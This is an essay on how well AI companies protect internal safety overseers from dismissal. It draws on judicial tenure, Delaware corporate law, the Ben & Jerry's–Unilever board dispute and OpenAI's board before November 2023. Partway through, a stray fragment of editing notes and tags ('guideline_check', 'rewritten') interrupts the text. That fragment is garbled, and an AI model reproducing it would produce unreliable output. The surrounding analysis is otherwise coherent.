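# Fixed terms and removal protection for safety overseers inside AI companies

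## What protects an overseer from dismissal, and five ways round it

AI companies, like other companies, answer to their investors and executives, but a few also answer to a nonprofit board or a group of trustees. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control after the organisation started taking investors' money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and gave them the right to elect a majority of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, traces it to the founders' view that outside laws and norms do not yet constrain AI developers as they constrain the makers of other powerful technologies. Until they do, someone inside the company has to be able to say no. That is the job of overseers, the directors,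 trustees, committee members or officers who check a developer's decisions on safety or mission.

An overseer sometimes has to tell executives not to release a product, or tell investors that they will earn less. If those same people can dismiss the overseer, the overseer has a reason to go easy on them. This can happen even if no one is ever dismissed, because an overseer who expects to be dismissed for objecting can let a doubtful decision through, or raise a concern so mildly that no one has to act on it. An outsider can therefore learn little from a long period without dismissals, since the overseer could be independent and widely respected or simply timid.

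### Judges as the model

Constitutional lawyers have worked on this problem for much longer, because a government appoints and pays the judges whom citizens ask to rule against that government. Under Article III of the US Constitution, federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour", and Congress may not cut their pay while they serve. The Heritage Foundation's *The Good Behavior Clause* explains that "good Behaviour" is a legal term granting an office for life in the absence of misbehaviour. Congress can remove a judge by impeachment for treason, bribery or other serious offences, but by long practice it does not do so for a judge's rulings.

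Alexander Hamilton, a leading advocate of the US Constitution, defended permanent tenure for judges while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution. In *The Federalist 78* (Hamilton, 1788), he argued that courts are weak because the executive controls the armed forces and the legislature controls public money, while judges have only their judgment and depend on the executive even to carry out their rulings. This weakness puts judges in constant danger of intimidation, and Hamilton thought nothing would help them resist it as much as permanent tenure.

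Hamilton then rejected temporary appointments, "however regulated, or by whomsoever made". If the executive or the legislature made them, judges would defer to that branch. If the two shared the power, judges would be afraid to displease either, and if the people chose, judges would court popularity. He also argued, on practical grounds, that few people combine the learning and integrity the work requires, and that a temporary post would not tempt them away from a lucrative legal practice.

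Hamilton (1788) turned next to pay, writing in *The Federalist 79* that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." Some state constitutions had promised judges "permanent" salaries, but legislatures had found ways around that wording. The federal rule is stricter. Congress may raise a sitting judge's salary, since money loses value over a lifetime in office, but may never lower it. Hamilton also defended the lack of any power to remove a judge for inability. He argued that nobody knows how to measure the faculties of the mind, and that a power to try would serve personal and party grudges more often than the public good.

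Congress borrowed part of this model for independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. A president could dismiss the commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This is a form of removal for cause (dismissal for stated reasons such as misconduct, not for disagreement), and it let them regulate with some independence from the White House. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the commissioners' protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). On the same day it upheld removal for cause for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, by five votes to four.

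Neither ruling governs private companies, but the majority's reasoning in *Slaughter* states the case against tenure well. The majority held that people who wield executive power must answer to the President, and that they do so only if the President can dismiss them. It also relied on Hamilton, who wrote elsewhere in *The Federalist* that a president's deputies should be subject to the president's superintendence. That is consistent with his support for permanent judges, which rested partly on the view that judges could do little harm by themselves. An overseer in an AI company who only gives advice resembles Hamilton's judge, but one who can dismiss the chief executive or halt a product has much more power, and their errors could do great harm if nobody can remove them.

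### Four protections

How hard an overseer is to dismiss depends on who appoints them, how long their term runs, who may remove them and on what grounds, and who controls their pay. An arrangement can be strong on one of these and weak on another.

Whoever appoints an overseer can get round protection from dismissal by picking someone agreeable. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the belief that led a few firms to take some appointments away from investors. Investors choose ordinary directors and often tie their pay to the share price, so on this view they will not put society's interests ahead of those of shareholders.

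How well a "for cause" rule protects an overseer depends heavily on who decides what counts as cause. In the Federal Reserve case, President Trump tried to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the government argued that cause included any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, and that no court could review the President's finding. Cook argued for a short list of serious failings. The Court thought the government's definition too lenient and Cook's too strict, but did not adopt its own. It held that she was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before removal, and that a court could keep her in office while she fought the case. A company charter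 that allows removal only "for cause", without defining cause or requiring a hearing, protects its overseers much less than it appears to.

The way a company pays its overseers can undo their other protections. Under Delaware law the board sets directors' compensation unless the company's rules provide otherwise, so overseers who are a minority on a board depend on the majority for their fees. Paying overseers in shares also gives them the same financial interest as the investors they may have to overrule.

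### What a fixed term gives and takes away

A fixed term is a set period in office, after which the overseer leaves or must be chosen again. Combined with a rule that allows removal only for cause, it lets an overseer stay in office after angering the chief executive. Without any limit on removal, it gives almost no protection, because shareholders can then remove a director at any time, even one with a three-year term.

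When a protected term ends, whoever decides on reappointment can drop the overseer by non-renewal, without showing misconduct or holding a hearing. An overseer who wants to stay knows this from the start, and has more reason to be on good terms with the decision-maker as the date approaches.

If an overseer can be removed during a term only for misconduct, the protection still depends on the length of the term and whether it is renewable. Over nine years, an overseer on one-year renewable terms comes up for renewal eight times, while one with a single nine-year term never does. The renewal decision needs no grounds, and the overseer on one-year terms is always less than twelve months from the next one, which is not far from employment at will with a notice period.

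The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European states, made a change of this kind in 2010. The judge from the accused state always takes part in the case, and before the change judges served six-year terms and could be reappointed. The reform gave them a single nine-year term so that they would not be tempted to placate their home governments, according to Agence Europe's *PACE calls for increased independence for ECHR judges*. *Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) studied the opinions that judges wrote under the two systems. After the change, judges wrote more opinions overall, more of them criticised the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. The same treaty also changed other parts of the court's procedure, so the new term may not account for the whole shift, but the shift is in the direction Hamilton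 would have predicted.

A single long term does not make an overseer fully independent. In a 2014 resolution, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe warned that governments might still have leverage over judges below retirement age, because some had struggled to find suitable work after leaving the court. A mid-career overseer who hopes to keep working in the AI industry is in much the same position.

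Long terms also keep poorly chosen overseers in office. Someone appointed in 2017 to a nine-year term on an AI company's board would have taken office five years before ChatGPT appeared, and the company would have had to keep them until 2026 despite any gaps in their knowledge.

The case for renewable terms depends partly on who decides the renewal. Judges on the Court of Justice of the European Union serve renewable terms and vote in secret so that governments cannot punish individual judges. *Shaping the Bench* (2026), a study of potential reappointments to that court, found that secrecy fails to protect judges from governments that drop them on ideological grounds. Reappointment was still common, because governments also valued judges with influence over case law. Where judges chose colleagues for influential positions, governments in effect relied on those peers' assessments, and high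 performers were more likely to stay. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers re-evaluate them often. Renewal by peers keeps the decision away from the executives, but it does little to protect a trustee whom the other trustees want to remove.

### What company law supplies by default

Nearly everything so far concerns public offices, whose terms are set by a constitution or statute. In a company, the starting point is corporate law, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is mostly Delaware's. Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the company's business or directs its management, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding document) provides otherwise. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the board chooses the chief executive and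 other senior officers. Officers serve for whatever term the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or the board prescribe, so even a senior head of safety has no tenure by default.

Directors have a little more protection, because their fellow directors cannot remove them. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that only shareholders can. Under section 141(k), holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote in a director election may remove any director, or the whole board, "with or without cause". A shareholder with 51% of the votes can therefore dismiss a director for asking awkward questions about safety, and does not need to claim another reason.

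The main exception is the classified, or staggered, board. The company divides its directors into two or three classes, and shareholders elect one class each year. With three classes, each director serves three years, and a hostile majority of shareholders normally needs two annual elections to replace most of the board. Removing directors between elections would defeat the purpose of staggering their terms, so the law lets shareholders remove them only for cause, unless the certificate provides otherwise. A narrower exception applies to cumulative voting, which lets shareholders cast all their votes for one candidate. Under that system, when shareholders seek to remove only part of the board, a large enough minority can prevent a director from being removed without cause.

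A company without a classified board cannot simply write for-cause protection into its certificate. When VAALCO Energy's shareholders moved to remove its directors, the board announced that any such attempt would be void because the company's rules allowed removal only for cause. Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016) reports that a Delaware judge struck down the protection in December 2015 because VAALCO had neither a classified board nor cumulative voting. The shareholders could therefore remove its directors without giving a reason.

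Delaware law gives founders a stronger way to protect an overseer. The certificate of incorporation can give one class of stock the right to elect certain directors, and can set those directors' terms and voting powers. Only holders of that class can then vote on removing one of those directors without cause, even if other shareholders own almost the whole company by value. The overseer's protection therefore depends on who holds the special stock and who can remove those holders.

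Public benefit corporation status, which many people expect to provide further protection, lets directors delay a profitable product for safety's sake, but it also lets them ship it. Anthropic took this form at its founding. Directors of such a for-profit company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, their decision stands either way if it was informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it.

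Only shareholders, not members of the public, can enforce the balancing requirement in court, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, stock worth $2 million if that is less. Shareholders elect the directors of a public benefit corporation and can remove them under section 141(k), as in any other company. The corporate form therefore gives a safety-minded director a legal answer to angry investors, but they can still vote the director out.

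Nonprofits differ more sharply because they have no shareholders. Some have members, as a club does, and Delaware by default reads "members" wherever section 141 refers to stockholders. But many nonprofits have no members apart from the board itself, so no one else votes on who the directors are. Under the D.C. Code, the board of such a nonprofit may remove one of its own directors with or without cause, unless the articles or bylaws require cause. State attorneys general can take a charity to court, but they do not elect its board.

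A board like this is self-perpetuating, meaning its members choose and remove their own colleagues and successors. Hospitals have long run this way. Directors are almost completely protected from outsiders, because an investor who objects has no vote. But they may have no protection from each other, in which case a bare majority can expel the rest.

Fried and Reiter call these overseers agents without principals, and think the arrangement dangerous when the overseers can overrule investors. The usual criticism is that they will do too little, giving way whenever the company needs money or the founders and staff want something else. Fried and Reiter add that they may do too much, because a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity offers no way to reward good judgment, and nobody can replace a director who shows bad judgment. Such overseers could then hurt investors and set back their own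 mission. The argument rests on a small sample, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, of two firms, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. But it does identify a drawback of strong tenure, which stops investors from dismissing an overseer whether the overseer is right or wrong.

### Five ways round tenure

People can remove an overseer or make them ineffective in five ways, and a clause that blocks one often leaves the others open.

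The direct way is to remove the overseer, which depends on who holds the votes and whether they must give a reason. Pressuring the overseer to resign is also a form of removal. A Delaware director may resign at any time, and for-cause protection doesn't help someone whom colleagues or investors have worn down until leaving seems the least bad option.

A company can remove an overseer without dismissing them by waiting for the term to end and not renewing it. Under Delaware law, a director whose term has expired stays in office until someone elects a successor, but whoever controls the election still decides when the overseer leaves.

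text's absence of one, so none needs justifying. The last sentence adds a fact rather than a punchy line.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
A third way is to leave the overseers in place and add seats around them or keep seats empty. If three overseers control a five-seat board, others who can enlarge it to nine and fill the four new seats can put them in the minority without removing them. Empty seats can do as much damage, because a Delaware board normally needs a majority of its full number present to act. On a nine-seat board, four overseers can decide nothing while the other five seats are vacant. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes how this happens in government, when the Senate declines to confirm nominees and leaves an agency without a quorum. Overseers can also cause the problem themselves if they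 have the right to fill seats and are slow to use it.

Opponents who cannot remove an overseer under the existing rules may be able to change the rules. András Baka, president of Hungary's Supreme Court, publicly criticised the judicial reforms of a government that had won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010. The constitutional overhaul that followed replaced his court with a new one and ended his six-year term about three and a half years early. Nobody had to prove misconduct, because his post no longer existed. The European Court of Human Rights examined these events in *Baka v. Hungary*. Companies can try the same thing by amending a certificate, a bylaw or a trust agreement. Courts sometimes stop them. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk a company's board, in a dispute over whether it conflicted with the rules on removal by shareholders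 in section 141(k). More often, the protection depends on how hard the rules are to amend. A large enough majority of stockholders can alter Anthropic's trust, for example, without the trustees' consent.

The last way is to bypass overseers by leaving them in office while moving staff, money or decisions out of their reach. Congress could do this to an agency by giving its powers to other agencies. In a company, executives might make the important decisions in a subsidiary that the overseers do not supervise, or employees might leave together for a competitor, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023. Rules about terms or grounds for removal do not help here, because the overseers keep their posts. It helps to give overseers rights over the staff, money or decisions themselves, such as a veto over asset transfers or advance notice of major board decisions.

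## Ben & Jerry's, 2000–2025: a board its owner could not remove

Ben & Jerry's was the longest trial of these protections. Fried and Reiter write about OpenAI and Anthropic, but they begin with Ben & Jerry's because they know of no other earlier company where self-appointed people, whom they call guardians, could overrule profit-seeking investors for the sake of a mission. On paper, the owner could neither choose nor dismiss the guardians, and their authority had no end date. The owner had little reason to test this arrangement until 2021, and by the start of 2026 all the guardians were gone.

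### The bargain with Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and promoted political causes alongside the ice cream. They kept control after it sold shares to the public in 1984, but by 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak and other companies wanted to buy it. Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000. In the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support* (2026), a court brief filed jointly with the company's former independent directors, the plaintiffs say that Unilever told its chief counsel to design a governance structure that would make its bid stand out.

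Unilever became the only shareholder, and a sole shareholder can ordinarily replace the board at any time. To prevent this, the two sides made Ben & Jerry's a close corporation, a form in which Vermont law lets shareholders agree among themselves how to divide the company's powers. They then set out the terms for an unusual board in the merger agreement, a shareholders' agreement and the articles of incorporation.

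Ben & Jerry's, a Unilever subsidiary, had an eleven-seat board. Unilever filled two seats, one with the chief executive and one with another appointee. The other nine belonged to "Class I" directors, who elected their own colleagues, successors and chair by majority vote. They came up for re-election every year, but only their peers voted. Under section 6.14(a) of the merger agreement, Unilever could not remove a Class I director unless a majority of the remaining ones requested it in writing.

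Ronald Soiefer, the Unilever lawyer who worked on the deal, later said its permanence set it apart. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said. The directors now quote that remark against Unilever's successor.

Unilever could not remove the directors, but they had only the powers that the agreements expressly listed. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's historical social mission and the essential integrity of the brand, and it allocated the charitable budget. It could also block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and the use of the trademark if a majority reasonably judged them inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever had primary responsibility for everything else, including finance and operations, and chose the chief executive after consulting one or two board members in good faith.

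The chief executive directed all the staff, so the board had nobody of its own to carry out its decisions. The judges Hamilton described were in much the same position.

### Two quiet decades and the Israeli licence

For about twenty years the board and Unilever argued in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and by its own account Unilever backed down. The directors also resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. Fried and Reiter report that the directors considered suing Unilever more than once. None of these disputes seems to have cost Unilever much, so the fact that they stayed private is weak evidence of how well the arrangement would work in an expensive one.

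The expensive dispute was over a licence held by Avi Zinger, a businessman who had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel and in the territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders since the late 1980s. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in those territories. In July 2020, two years after Anuradha Mittal became chair, the board told management to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements there. A year later the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

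The split in powers led to a dispute the same day. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a sentence to the announcement promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors did not control the company's website, so they gave NBC News a separate statement accusing Unilever and the chief executive of violating the acquisition agreement.

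At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for buying into underperforming companies and pressing for changes, advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and joined Unilever's board in July 2022.

Unilever still could not dismiss the directors, so it bypassed them. In June 2022 it settled with Zinger by transferring to him the rights he needed to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he wished, including the Hebrew and Arabic trademarks but not the English ones. The directors kept their seats but could no longer block those sales by withholding a licence. Fortune (2022) reported that they voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. Unilever replied that it had the right to make the deal and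 had already closed it.

During that case, the directors complained that Unilever had refused to pay them. Hamilton had warned about this weakness in tenure. The two sides settled in December 2022, and Zinger kept his rights. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to give $5 million to human rights organisations chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever later agreed to pay a Palestinian farming business $2 million a year for at least ten years.

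The settlement held for less than two years. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked four public statements about Gaza, refused Mittal's choice of charities and threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members individually. Unilever denied the allegations, and an arbitrator had already found its refusal of the first two charities reasonable.

The next person to go was the chief executive, Dave Stever, who had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than thirty years. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) alleges that Peter ter Kulve, then head of Unilever's ice cream business, told Stever in February 2024, "You need to fix your board." Ter Kulve allegedly added that if the directors did not change, he would get rid of them or fire Stever. On 3 March 2025 Unilever told the board that it meant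 to replace Stever within days.

The merger agreement obliged Unilever to consult the directors about this, but not to obtain their consent. The directors say Unilever gave them four days to respond and withheld the papers they needed. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). If the directors are right, Unilever threatened an officer who had no protection to put pressure on directors it could not remove.

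### How a term limit became a means of removal

Unilever had announced in March 2024 that it would spin off its ice cream brands. The Magnum Ice Cream Company became a separate listed company on 6 December 2025, with ter Kulve as chief executive, and Unilever kept a 19.9% stake (The Spokesman-Review, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Fried and Reiter suspect that Unilever wanted, among other things, to stop the directors from costing it money. They add that a smaller and less newsworthy parent might have more freedom in dealing with the directors. According to the directors, Magnum had told investors that the demerger would not change Ben & Jerry's governance, but Magnum changed it within ten days.

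Magnum could not use the removal clause, because no majority of the independent directors had asked it to remove anyone. Instead, in mid-December, Magnum, which owned Ben & Jerry's through a holding company, amended the subsidiary's bylaws to set new conditions for serving on the board. The first condition limited directors to nine years, including years already served. Ben & Jerry's (2025) announced on 15 December that any director past the limit was "not eligible for annual re-election" in 2026. The other independent directors kept their right to elect members, but could no longer re-elect their longest-serving colleagues.

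Three directors had exceeded the term limit. Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008, lost her seat immediately, while Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson could stay until the end of the year. The term limit did not affect the newer directors, but a second condition required every director to sign Magnum's Code of Business Integrity. The company called this a reaffirmation of an existing duty, and Unilever's code had previously applied to directors. The directors objected that Magnum's code would give the company control over their personal phones and social media. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign.

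The independent directors had elected Chris Miller, a former head of the company's social mission, and ter Kulve had welcomed the appointment as "excellent news". Days later Magnum refused to seat Miller, citing the amended bylaws. It also changed the quorum rule so that the board could meet with no independent director present. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors were gone by late January. Both remaining directors had ties to the parent company.

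In its legal case, Magnum distinguishes between removing a director and deciding who is eligible to be one. It told the court that the merger agreement "remains unchanged", and it presents the nine-year limit as standard governance practice across the group. A spokesperson said the directors who would not sign the code "chose to make themselves ineligible" (Fortune, *They ain't got no soul*, 2026). On this view, Magnum did not remove any directors and so did not need the written request that a removal requires.

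The directors answer that a bylaw cannot take away a right that a contract has already secured, citing the 1879 New York decision *Kent v. Quicksilver Mining*. They also point out that the merger agreement's own definition of an "Ineligible Director" mentions no term limit. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the definition covers people who sat on the board when the agreement was signed and then obstructed the merger, for instance by disparaging it in public, and does not set general rules for who may serve.

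The first argument is much better. If the owner can apply any new condition to sitting directors, it could have set the limit at one year, and the promise not to remove anyone would have been worthless from the start.

European states also chose nine years when they wanted judges on the European Court of Human Rights to be more independent, so the length itself is not odd. But those judges know the length of their term when they take office, and governments cannot shorten it after an unwelcome ruling. If the nine-year limit at Ben & Jerry's had counted only service from December 2025, it would have removed nobody until 2034.

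After the independent directors were gone, nobody had an undisputed right to elect new ones. Magnum said in January 2026 that it would appoint an independent chair, who would then choose the others. In August the company named three new Class I directors: Nora Benavidez, a civil rights lawyer, and Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte, who both run nonprofits. It found them through an executive search, according to ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry's appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance*. In Wells-Spackman (2026), *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, a company spokesperson said the appointments complied with the merger agreement, while Cohen, the co-founder, said the company had added the directors improperly. The new directors may prove independent, but the merger agreement was meant to keep the owner from controlling how they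 were chosen.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The former directors added the December changes to their 2024 lawsuit, which Judge Kevin Castel is hearing in federal court in Manhattan. In spring 2026 they asked for an emergency order to stop the board from meeting without them on 15 April, and Castel refused. *The Judge Ruled. Here's What It Actually Means*, an article in The Rolling Cone, a campaign newsletter on the directors' side, reported that he still thought a breach of the merger agreement likely. Even if the report is accurate, a remark at an early hearing does not settle the case.

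On 21 August Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, and made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the plain meaning of the merger agreement gives the Class I directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. Euronext's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* reports that they can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and they can also pursue the missed settlement payments in their own names. Magnum told Just Food that the judge had decided only whether these claims could proceed, not whether they were right. The ruling therefore left open whether the term limit was a lawful eligibility rule or a forbidden removal.

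The part of the ruling about who may sue matters for other companies. Magnum had argued that the proper party to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's was either Magnum or Ben & Jerry's chief executive. Magnum appoints the chief executive, so the directors replied that this amounted to asking Magnum to sue itself. An overseer protected by a contract needs that contract to state a personal right to enforce it, because the people who broke it may control the company.

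Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving (Bloomberg Law, *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*, 2026). Unilever and Magnum have asked the court to dismiss the case. Magnum alleges that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity the company used to fund, announced in July, after Magnum cut off its money, that it would close by the end of the year.

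### Doing too much

Fried and Reiter use the episode to support their argument that unaccountable guardians can do too much as well as too little. Guardians lose nothing by making an expensive, futile gesture. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors either misjudged the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

Fried and Reiter do not count harm to investors by itself as failure. Guardians exist to give up some profit for the mission, so if they had cost Unilever money while ending the sales they objected to, the arrangement would arguably have worked as intended. Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" for guardians who hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. The Ben & Jerry's board got the opposite of what it wanted because Zinger began with a licence that the company could let lapse and ended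 up with permanent rights. Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 in the same way and regard Anthropic's failsafe as a sensible limit on the risk.

The evidence of harm to investors is mixed. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the July 2021 announcement, but it published disappointing results at about the same time, and the headline Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to commodity prices. They also list the departure of Unilever's chief executive as a consequence, but the headline they cite for that mentions Peltz's arrival and a "GSK debacle", meaning Unilever's failed bid for part of the drug company GSK. The divestments are easier to attribute to the announcement, and Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts them at almost $1 billion.

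The former directors deny that they defeated their own mission. In their brief with the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, they say that the board protected jobs and ingredients for decades and that Unilever then broke its promises. They also say that Unilever at first supported the decision on the settlements, whereas Fried and Reiter say it objected. The two sides also disagree about whether the board had the authority to make that decision. Fried and Reiter argue that the company's historical mission covered matters such as sustainable farming and philanthropy, and that its articles require the mission to be "nonpartisan". The directors reply that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on Cold War spending and the Gulf War before Unilever bought it.

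A court may yet side with the directors on much of this, but being within their rights would not have kept the ice cream out of the settlements. They had a say over the brand but none over the company's finances, and they started a dispute that Unilever could end by disposing of an asset. A safety overseer would be in a similar position if it vetoed a product that executives could transfer to another company.

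Both accounts come from people with some involvement. The directors' version is a pleading, written to win a case. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he does not name the dispute or the side that hired him. His involvement is a reason to check the paper's stronger claims, such as its description of Mittal's motives, against the court filings, though not a reason to dismiss its argument.

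The small number of cases is a bigger difficulty. Fried and Reiter count three companies with guardians of this kind, and only at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI did investors have no way to dismiss them. Both of those arrangements failed, though the one at Ben & Jerry's ran for twenty years first. These cases show that guardians can do too much, but there are too few to estimate how often that happens.

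Magnum did eventually get rid of the directors, which also complicates the claim that they were protected from removal. Fried and Reiter respond that the legality of the move is disputed, and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, behaved as if the directors could not be removed. That behavior is probably the best evidence that the removal clause worked for a time. Unilever put up with lawsuits, divestments and public attacks from its own subsidiary without trying to dismiss the board directly.

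Some other companies are controlled by mission-minded organizations and have had much less conflict. The Hershey Trust controls the chocolate company Hershey, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, and both companies have outside investors. But the trust funds a school and the foundation gives grants, largely from their companies' earnings, so their interests usually match those of the other shareholders. They rarely have to ask investors to give up a profitable product for the sake of the mission, as a safety overseer at an AI company might.

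## OpenAI's board before November 2023

OpenAI's founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit in Delaware in December 2015 to fund AI research for the public benefit. Fried and Reiter point out that its directors could overrule investors because it began as a nonprofit, and that regulation by Delaware and California made this arrangement hard to discard. OpenAI never set out to design an unusual board, whereas Ben & Jerry's and Unilever negotiated theirs clause by clause.

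### Investors without a vote

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary with a "capped-profit" structure, which limited what investors and employees could earn. The earliest investors could make up to a hundred times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. According to a chart that Fortune (2023) reviewed, in late 2022 the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and minority investors, including Microsoft and several venture capital firms.

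OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for the holding company, warns investors in a boxed notice on its cover that the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The company may never make a profit, the notice adds, and may spend all its cash on research without owing its members anything. Members could not withdraw without the company's consent and had no power to remove a director. The company could force a member out if it decided in good faith that the member's continued presence would be materially harmful.

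Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI on these terms without getting a board seat, as the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* describes. Microsoft still had influence. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that votes are only part of what controls a startup, because whoever supplies its capital and computing power can threaten to stop. Directors who care only about the mission may give in to that threat if the company would otherwise fail.

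### What the bylaws said

OpenAI's first bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016. They are public because OpenAI had to file them with California's attorney general, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The bylaws made the directors the corporation's only members, and gave the members the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, set the number of seats and amend the bylaws. Under the certificate of incorporation, filed a month earlier, the corporation was to have no members. The two documents are not quite consistent, but under either one, nobody outside the board could vote on who sat on it.

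Directors came up for election every year and needed a majority of the votes at the meeting. The members could remove a director at any time "with or without cause". The bylaws did not require a hearing or a statement of reasons, and did not stop directors from voting on their own removal.

The procedure for removing a director was even looser than the grounds. When directors acted as members, a majority could sign a written consent without a meeting or advance notice to the others. When they acted as a board, for example to dismiss the chief executive, they needed either every director's written consent or a meeting with at least 48 hours' notice to each director. Removing a director was therefore easier than dismissing an executive. On a board of six, four directors could sign a consent removing the other two, who might not learn of it until afterwards. The four would then be the whole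 board and could dismiss a chief executive by unanimous written consent the same day.

Some of these rules may have changed by 2023. The 2016 bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* counts eight by 2019, so the members had presumably amended at least that clause. The majority rule seems to have survived, since a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a report on the court documents by the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. The report attributes this finding to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

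An OpenAI director was better protected from outsiders than a federal judge is, but much less protected from colleagues. Congress can impeach a judge, while OpenAI's investors had no procedure for removing a director, even for misconduct. But directors did not have a judge's permanent tenure, and a majority of the board could remove one without showing misconduct. The one-year term added no protection, because the majority that could decline to renew a director could also remove that director before the term ended.

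Pay gave directors no protection either. The bylaws let the board grant them a reasonable fee but did not stop it from cutting the fee later. Three of the six directors in November 2023 also worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Fortune reported at the time that no director was allowed a financial interest in OpenAI, but Sutskever's testimony does not support this. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit, he answered a question about his equity at the time of Altman's dismissal by saying he had not been concerned about losing it. He also confirmed that he held a stake when he left in 2024.

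The other three directors were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI had kept investors out of the choice of overseers, but it had given three of the six votes to the chief executive and two of his senior colleagues, whom the outsiders oversaw. The merger agreement at Ben & Jerry's had given Unilever's appointees far less weight on that company's board.

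### From nine directors to six

OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, resigned in March because of possible conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left the same month. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left that summer while running for president.

The remaining six could not agree on replacements. The New York Times reported that they had vetted four candidates for one seat without choosing any, and that the stalemate deepened the split dividing Altman and Brockman from other directors. Each appointment mattered more than on a larger board, since a new director would also vote on whether the existing ones stayed.

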